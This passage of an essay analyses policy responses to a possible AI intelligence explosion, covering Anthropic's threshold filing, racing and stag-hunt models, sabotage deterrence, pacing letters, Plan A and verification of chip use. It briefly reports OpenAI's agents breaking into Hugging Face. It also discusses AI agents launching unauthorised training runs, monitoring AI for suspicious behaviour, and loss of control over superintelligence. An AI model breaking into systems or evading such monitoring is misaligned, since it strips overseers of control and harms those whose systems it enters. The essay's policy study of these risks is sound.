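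Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires companies doing so to disclose material risks. Zinner compares three versions of the document it filed with the securities regulator. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The 10 November version included the declaration that it had met the threshold, and cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

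Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also describes the change between the November versions, citing Gizmodo. A day before the last filing, Anthropic had published safety documentation for its new model, Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to meet the threshold. The two judgements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

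A share-offering document is an odd place to announce this. Sceptics could dismiss it as advertising, as IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) points out, since investors may like a company whose product improves itself. But companies can also get into legal trouble for leaving out a known risk, so their lawyers have a reason to include anything that might be true. Both pressures favour disclosure, so the filing is weaker evidence that the threshold has been met than a reluctant admission would be. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. The determination appeared in the filing five days later, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

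Outsiders can't check the determination either. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. A trigger based on expectations comes earlier but is harder to verify, and this trade-off seems hard to avoid unless an independent body can inspect the forecasts.

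Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Zinner describes plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, do ambitious security research, and test models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic also lists stricter measures for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This illustrates premise 5, since a company that fears its rivals will choose a weaker response to its own trigger than the one it thinks everyone should adopt.

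A company can also change its own trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic about the February 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects any developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some reason to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. To its credit, Anthropic did declare the threshold met in November, when it could have argued that no current model met it.

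If METR's plausible date is right, nearly four months passed between the crossing and the declaration. In Chan and colleagues' model, the pace rises from double to tenfold in seven and a half months, so a delay that long would take up more than half of that period. The delay did little visible harm this time because people still direct the research, but a trigger this slow would be of little use during an intelligence explosion.

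On 30 November Amodei announced a different kind of safeguard. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although he recommends 60 to 90 days. This sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. Even if every other step took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait only four. Nobody has to decide whether an explosion has begun, because the rule slows development little while generations take months and has more effect as they get shorter. But it limits only how often AI improves. As Ord's squaring example showed, four generations a year can still produce enormous growth if each gain is much larger than the last.

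### MacAskill's convention

Anthropic's trigger applies to one company, but the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes one for states in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February. Governments would use technical benchmarks to define a specific, verifiable point at which an intelligence explosion counts as under way, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had reached it.

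The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month and holding an international convention during the pause. Any country that verifiably paused its own development could send delegates, who would draft treaties on limits to AI development and its spread, safety investment, newly accessible resources on Earth and in space, the protection of democracy, economic power once human labour matters less, and the rights of digital beings.

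One attraction of the plan is that countries would make the commitment before anyone knows exactly who will benefit from breaking it. Once a government sees that it is about to gain a decisive lead, it has much less reason to negotiate. MacAskill wants the convention to meet in the brief period before such a lead becomes irreversible, but late enough for advanced AI to help the delegates. If the threshold for calling the convention is too low, other countries may not believe that anything extraordinary is happening, and the AI may not yet be much help, but if it is too high, the United States may no longer want to share power.

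Reaching a major international agreement within a month has some precedent. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and agreed on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in about three weeks. But British and American officials had worked on rival drafts for more than two years beforehand, and the conference dealt only with money. MacAskill's convention would have a much wider agenda and would probably need draft treaties, and some agreement about how to vote, before the pause began. Countries would also have to ratify whatever the delegates signed, and the Bretton Woods agreements took until December 1945 to come into force. The pause might need to last longer than a month, or the convention might have to agree on temporary limits first.

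The United States might keep most of its lead if it paused for a month and China did not. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. At the current pace, a month's pause would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, but the loss would grow if progress sped up. If China were also progressing ten times as fast as today, it could make ten months' worth of today's progress during the pause. The United States would then be taking a much greater risk when the trigger went off than when it made the promise, and a future president could break the promise. Verifying that other countries had stopped would reduce the risk, but the technology to do that has to exist before the pause begins.

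The expert panel would have the same difficulty as METR's staff, who still disagree after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data. If the panel needed that long, its decision would take more than twice as long as the pause it was meant to start. It would need continuous access to companies' data so that it was already following the trend when the important results arrived. MacAskill's convention therefore depends on the reporting and auditing that advocates of transparency want anyway.

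### What to do now on each view

How much of this is worth doing depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. In the table, "no explosion" means that AI keeps improving at about its current pace, "slow acceleration" means that progress speeds up over five to twenty years, and the last view is that by the end of 2028, years of progress will happen within months. The judgements are based only on the arguments about timing. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence however slowly it arrives, for example, would judge the last row differently. Research on verification is worthwhile on all three views because it costs little and countries could use the results for other agreements about AI, though the case for it is weakest if there is no explosion.

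| Measure | No explosion | Slow acceleration | Explosion within two years | Worth taking on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on automation, pace and incidents | Worth the small cost | Lets lawmakers see when to act | Urgent, as governments may get no other warning | Yes |
| Independent auditors with access to company data | Helps with ordinary safety problems | Builds experience before it is needed | Urgent, since auditors need time to learn | Yes |
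| Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Useful anyway | Useful, with time to do it well | Urgent, though much of it would come too late | Yes |
| Research on verification | Modest benefit | Ready when negotiations start | Urgent, as no treaty can rely on it yet | Yes |
| A trigger with a prepared response | Little benefit, and a risk of false alarms | Best fit, with time to test and adjust it | Useful if set low and ready within months | No |
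| Binding limits on the pace of AI now | Not justified by speed | Probably premature | Justified if well designed and rivals take part | No |

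## Why the same premise can favour racing

If an intelligence explosion would give its first owner a decisive lead over every rival, a government may decide that it has to get there first. Advocates of coordination usually treat such competition (premise 5) as an obstacle that an agreement would remove, but the same evidence can persuade one official to support a treaty and another to build more data centres. The hypothesis is only about how fast AI improves, so it can't show which of them is right. That also depends on whether anyone could control the result and whether rivals would hold back.

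### Two games

In this hypothetical example, two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraining AI development and racing towards an intelligence explosion. The numbers in the table are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each state, and higher is better.

| What the states do | If the winner controls the result | If a racer is likely to lose control |
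|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

If the winner controls the result, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it. An agreement works only if it changes the payoffs, for example through a penalty that takes more than 1 from a state that races alone.

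If a racer is likely to lose control, racing against a restrained rival is worth 2, while restraint is worth 3, so each side does better to restrain itself if it expects the other to. But if the other side races, racing is still better, because it is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If q is the probability that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half.

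Real governments would be unsure which game they were in. Let c be the probability that the winner keeps control. Weighting the two sets of payoffs by c and 1 − c, restraint is the better choice when

q × (1 − c) > 1/2

A state that puts the chance of control at 25% must be at least 67% sure that the other side will hold back before it has reason to do the same. At 40% it must be at least 83% sure, and from 50% upwards no amount of trust is enough. Different payoffs ranked in the same order would move these cut-offs, but a state confident enough of control would still race against a rival it trusted completely.

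One confident state is enough to start a race. Suppose state A thinks the winner would have a 10% chance of controlling its superintelligence, and state B thinks the chance is 60%. B races whatever A does. A knows this and does better by racing too, even though it expects the winner to lose control. Reassuring B about A's intentions would not change this outcome, but evidence that superintelligence is hard to control might.

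Repetition is the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats gains 1 extra point once, but its rival can then race as well, which leaves the cheater 1 point worse off in every later round. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. A decisive lead would remove this protection, because the loser could no longer retaliate. In this respect, a sharp intelligence explosion makes cooperation harder than a slow rivalry. A brief or modest explosion falls in between, because the loser can still respond.

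### How much caution survives a race

States that race can still choose how carefully to do it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

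In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

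Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. More surprisingly, ignorance of capabilities is always safest. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader knows how close the runner-up is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6.

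The teams in this model can't stop, slow down or make a deal, and one of them always builds the AI, so the numbers apply to a race that nobody can call off.

### Whether rivals can stop together

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is hard to achieve.

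In their model two companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is final. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Every advance by the leader also risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good. When the risk is low, each company wants to continue whatever its rival does, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops, as in the stag hunt. (They note that the model may also apply to states.)

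If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point without any treaty. Beyond that point, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because continuing adds more danger than profit. Each company therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping first.

When news travels slowly, a company that has stopped keeps falling behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes.

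Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company suspects its rival of being a "crazy" type that never stops. With too little trust, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither company gains by changing its strategy alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies might stop at once or might race forever. With high trust, two reasonable companies are unlikely to race forever. If each company doubles the odds it assigns to the other being reasonable, the upper limit on the probability of an endless race between them falls to a quarter of its previous value. A sane government that is confident it can control superintelligence would behave like the "crazy" type, so each side has to trust its rival's beliefs as well as its honesty.

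Faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If the model's unit of time is a year, the outcome depends on the average delay as follows:

| Average delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | The companies can stop together, though they may also race |
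| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | They always race |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first pays, so a race between reasonable companies is no longer certain |

If news that a rival has stopped takes a long time to arrive, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so a company that expects both to stop might as well stop too. A shorter delay makes waiting more tempting, and if both companies wait, neither stops. One company can risk stopping first and expect a reasonable rival to follow only when the delay is shorter still. A little trust is enough in this example because the risk is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster from one year of racing. At lower risks, the companies would need to trust each other more.

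In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both companies go at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both companies paced themselves to stay level with safety research, they could have 10% growth with no risk. Both are then better off pacing if racing carries a risk equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 10% a year, but that does not guarantee that they would pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their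 profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Pacing becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger, but their teams can respond to a close rival only by cutting corners, whereas the companies here can also slow down. Publishing who is ahead, without any way to slow down together, could therefore lead companies to race more recklessly.

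In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark of Anthropic sums up *Racing to Ruin* as a case for "trust, but verify". On his reading, a slowdown would require companies to share information about their AI development and give others the means to check it, much as in nuclear arms control. That is reasonable, but the example with the 8% chance shows that better monitoring may not always help.

Warnings can also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the technology already built remains dangerous even after everyone stops. Companies facing a severe background risk then have less future to protect, so they race for longer. Advocates who convince leaders that catastrophe is nearly certain whatever they do may therefore weaken the case for restraint. To be useful, a warning needs to show that *further* progress would add to the danger.

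### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold each other back without trust or an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

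The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's centre, also makes this argument. A state that builds superintelligence can use it to threaten rivals, unless it fails to keep control of the AI, which then threatens everyone. Rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to stop the project with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, the threat alone may deter them all from building it.

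In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose sabotage leaves a lone racer with 1 instead of 4. Racing against a restrained rival is then worse than restraint if sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time. If the rival notices 60% of attempts and half of its attacks work, sabotage succeeds only 30% of the time, and the racer gets 3.1 on average, slightly more than the 3 it would get from restraint. Deterrence therefore depends on whether rivals can detect a bid for superintelligence and stop it, and critics doubt that they can do either.

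AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is about detection. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that nobody could overlook, whereas MAIM requires a state to notice a project and sabotage it before it succeeds. A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to notice, since it could run on chips the rival had known about for years. It would also leave little time to act. If progress ran ten times as fast as today, the target would make more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace while a saboteur spent six weeks preparing.

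States would also have to know what they were forbidden to do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Even METR's staff disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less than they did. MIRI also questions whether sabotage can stop a rival's progress. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge can survive elsewhere.

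Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that states would find it hard to tell who had attacked them and that their ability to retaliate is uncertain. A training run might fail because of sabotage or an ordinary bug. Secrecy protects the attacker, but a state that doesn't realise it was attacked can't learn from the attack what its rival won't tolerate.

Better security could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet companies have good reasons to improve security, such as stopping criminals from stealing their models. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Lonergan gives MAIM as an example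 of hype about how AI will transform deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) insist in their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Wildeford finds it unclear whether the original proposal predicts how states will behave or recommends what they should do. The critics' objections are strong reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, but they are weaker evidence that states won't try it, because frightened governments sometimes do things that work badly. Chan and colleagues also warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A state that plans to win a race should therefore account for the risk of attack.

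### The case for getting there first

The best argument for racing starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader who is further ahead takes more precautions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a related view in a list of 23 policy ideas that Clark summarises. It aims, among other things, to extend the American lead and so give the country more time to manage automated AI research. But it also recommends keeping international cooperation possible, so wanting a lead doesn't commit anyone to an all-out race.

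A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. A country six months ahead could pause for three months and remain in front, but it would have to pause just when continuing promised the greatest advantage. An intelligence explosion would also make the same lead less useful for safety, because each month would bring far more progress for the leader's researchers to check. Meanwhile, the rival sees only that the leader is pulling ahead. Unless the leader's promise to slow down is credible, the rival has strong reason to speed up, steal the technology or sabotage it.

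For some people, the strongest reason to race is who would win otherwise. Someone who thinks a hostile government with superintelligence would be as bad as an AI disaster is at full enmity in the model. Such a person understands the risk and may accept a good deal of it to prevent that outcome. Their disagreement with advocates of restraint is partly moral and partly about whether the winner would control the superintelligence. If the winner is likely to lose control of it, the winner's values matter much less.

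Other opponents of slowing down distrust government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that it could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A limit on the largest training runs might well do this if it stopped newcomers from catching up. This risk is a reason to design limits carefully, and perhaps to reject particular ones, but it doesn't show that a race would be safe.

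Finally, some people think both sides overestimate what the winner would gain. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a lead of a few months is unlikely to become decisive, which weakens the cases for an emergency agreement and an emergency race about equally. A government can't consistently use his estimate to dismiss calls for restraint while racing for a decisive lead.

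### The claim that restraint is futile

The economist Noah Smith, who describes himself as agnostic about an intelligence explosion, argued in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, that the debate about one may hardly matter. He wrote that if an explosion begins at some level of ability, AI will reach that level. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, and preventing it would require a complete halt, which he considers impossible. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because automation is so advantageous that laws against it merely ensure that someone else gets the advantages first.

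Smith doesn't expect the extra time to make an explosion safe, either. Slower progress might help alignment researchers keep up with steadily improving AI, but they would fall behind as soon as an explosion began, and the superintelligent AI would then determine its own alignment. He adds that even at today's pace, AI will probably become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years, so it isn't obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous than what is already happening.

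Smith's arithmetic is right, but a delay of two to five years may be very useful. Auditors could learn to track automation in that time, and five years is nearly enough for a law like the EU's AI Act. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concludes that "we need more time". Delay still achieves little if nobody uses it, as Smith suspects.

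Smith also assumes that pacing affects only when an explosion starts. Some rules would slow the explosion itself, such as the waiting period that Amodei recommends before a new model may help to improve the next. Enforcement would be a problem, because developers would have to obey such a rule when they were most tempted to break it, but there are still possibilities between a slightly later explosion and a permanent halt.

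Vinge's argument depends on the advantages going to whoever moves first. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt a racer expects to lose control and would rather hold back if others do. States have also shown that restraint is possible by giving up technologies some of them could have pursued, such as human cloning, though superintelligence would tempt governments far more than cloning does. Agreements can fail when nobody checks compliance. Most states banned biological weapons under a 1972 convention, but it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it.

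Smith's view of control also undermines the case for racing. If a superintelligent AI would decide for itself what it wants, the country that builds it first gains very little. Racing makes sense only if the AI's owner could direct it, and in that case people can still affect the outcome by what they do beforehand, including how much time they give themselves to learn to direct it.

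## The agreements proposed and what governments and companies have done

Smith doubts that restraint is possible, and so in effect rejects premise 6, that an agreement is feasible and would do more good than harm. Whether the premise is true depends on the agreement. A government can require reports from its own companies without asking any other state, and with little burden. A worldwide halt would need inspectors wherever there are many AI chips, and might delay any benefits of better AI by decades.

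The table lists the main proposals from the least restrictive to the most.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | How others check | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and auditors | Nothing at first | Frontier developers in one country | Auditors work inside the companies | An explosion is possible |
| Human approval and minimum safeguards | Automated research that people don't understand or can't secure | Frontier developers everywhere | Mostly through the developers' own reports | AI may soon do most AI research |
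| Pacing | The speed of automated AI development | The United States first, then other states | With tools that don't exist yet | Automation could speed up progress by an unknown amount |
| Plan A | Rapid explosions, and superintelligence until about 2040 | The United States and China, then others | Open research and controls on chips | Superintelligence would otherwise come around 2030 |
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research into better AI | The United States and China, then nearly all states | Inspectors, chip tracking and interviews | Superintelligence is too dangerous at any speed |

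### Reports and auditors inside companies

Besides standard reports on automation and the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside some companies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by keeping resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, as does the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in supervising national banks. An inspector who is at an AI company every day might learn things that never reach a report, such as that staff had stopped reading the code their AI agents write, or that they planned to let a new model choose the training data for the next one.

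The strictest requirements would apply either to companies whose systems are at the frontier in AI research or to those whose systems exceed a fixed level of ability at it. Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level in 2027 and a rival reaches it in 2028. If the leader's systems have improved further by then, a rule for the frontier alone would miss the rival, while a rule fixed at the dangerous level would cover both.

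Chan and colleagues also list restrictions that governments could prepare now and impose later. Governments could require developers to run automated research on networks with no internet connection. Data centre operators could work out how to pause particular research jobs. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. The best score on Epoch's public index normally rises by about 14 points a year, so a limit of 20 points would have no effect until progress was about 40% faster than usual. Such a limit would do almost no harm if no intelligence explosion came, although developers would have a strong reason to dispute the measurements.

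### A red line on self-improvement

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or another AI unless people explicitly approved the work and took part in it. The proposal leaves open what counts as approval, so a manager who approves a thousand AI-designed experiments with one click has arguably complied. It also sets no speed limit, so a company could comply and still go through an intelligence explosion if its staff approved work quickly enough.

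In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed minimum safeguards after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They argue that by the time AI agents do most of a developer's internal research, the developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

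By their definition of "most", a laboratory has reached that point when losing its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already meet this test. If coding agents multiply its researchers' output by 2.5, as Kwa guesses, losing them would cut output by 60%, while halving the staff would cut it by about half. But if the multiple is only about 1.6, as Rush's lower estimate of useful code implies, losing the agents would cut output by only 37%.

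Clymer and colleagues describe a further level of AI capability, close to an intelligence explosion, that they say AI may never reach. AI agents would reach it if they could improve AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues say that before that point, developers should be ready to warn their home governments quickly about new dangers, and to stop well-funded attackers and AI systems from stealing their software.

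None of this is binding, and they call their thresholds communication tools rather than triggers for action. Still, researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab agreed on these minimums with colleagues from Western institutions, which is mildly encouraging for premise 6. Less encouragingly, they estimate that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so developers who started in 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest.

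### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for more in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which is based directly on the intelligence explosion hypothesis. In its opening, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress.

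According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the decision to use the tools would come later.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, as akrolsmir recorded in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). All but 18 signatories worked for four American companies: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and thezvi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. This is good evidence that many people who would have to slow down are willing to consider it, but it doesn't show whether Chinese developers, whose cooperation an international effort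 would need, are also willing.

Support for pacing doesn't always come from a belief in an intelligence explosion. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. He wanted society to have time to harden itself against new capabilities. That reason would also apply if dangerous models arrived at a steady rate, without an intelligence explosion.

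Amodei appealed to AI self-improvement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that it was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can admit evaluators on its own. Coordination is harder, partly because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Even then, an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

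In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought other parts of the case were less clear. They therefore looked for measures that a government would be unlikely to regret if an intelligence explosion never happened.

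### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, at its simplest, as an arms control deal. If the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, each can take its time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

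The deal would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so that progress stayed closer to its historical pace. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques. Outside researchers could then look for dangerous practices, and companies in several countries could catch up with the leader. The blogger Buteau explains that the plan also aims to prevent any state from breaking the deal by suddenly using a large cluster of chips to build superintelligence. One way is to give each side a kill switch for chips that the other acquires after the deal.

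Governments would be reluctant to let a rival switch off data centres on their own territory, and hackers would try to take control of the switch. But the switch would make cheating less attractive, because a state that raced alone could lose its newest chips as soon as its rival noticed.

The political obstacles to Plan A may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. A commenter on the announcement objected that the plan assumes political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, including the idea of a race with China to superintelligence. The commenter argued that leaders who did accept this view might simply take over the AI companies. The case for Plan A also depends more on fast progress than the case for the milder proposals does. If superintelligence would not arrive before 2040 even without the plan, states would have accepted a great deal of intrusion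 for little delay.

### MIRI's halt

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those that use more than 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a common high-end AI chip) or equivalent hardware would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

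An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A group small enough to escape monitoring therefore could not train a very large model. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in under six hours.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and put pressure on those that refused to join. Restrictions might end once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

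Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Someone who rejects the halt could therefore still support the first stage, which overlaps with what Chan and colleagues recommend.

### What inspectors can see

Most of these proposals are worth little if a country can't tell whether its rival is complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of high-end chips. These include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes for staff. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Chan and colleagues cite this work and an Oxford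 report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), when they ask governments to prepare verification tools.

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so sales records give a rough idea of how many each country should have. Electricity use is another clue, since 100,000 H100s and their cooling and other equipment draw about 150 megawatts, as much as a city. Scher and colleagues would add compulsory reports from owners, surprise inspections and intelligence gathering.

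Inspectors with access to a data centre could recognise a large training run without reading the company's code. Such a run uses thousands of chips, which work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange updates. Each copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips to answer requests, and little data passes between the groups. Inspectors could usually tell the two apart with a device that measures traffic between groups of chips.

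A software intelligence explosion is harder to see because the AIs doing the research are finished models answering requests. From outside, 50,000 chips serving customers look much like 50,000 chips running AI agents that are inventing better training methods. The agents' experiments may be small, and the result may be a few pages of code. This could all happen in a data centre that inspectors had already approved, without new chips or an oversized training run. Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers would remain private, so the plan would need a way to keep research out of them.

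Inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for to notice an explosion of this kind. They could compare a company's total computing power with the amount it bills to customers. If customers used only 30%, inspectors could ask for records of the rest. They could also test the newest internal models continuously, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and ask the company to explain any sudden jump in capability. Both methods would expose commercial secrets, and inspections between rival states would also expose military ones.

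Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to ban, so inspectors could speak to many of them. But a laboratory that automated most of its research would need fewer people who understood it, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers just when other countries most needed them. Verification will therefore be easier to set up while people still do much of the work, which supports premise 4 whether or not progress accelerates sharply.

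### Would a limit on chips be enough?

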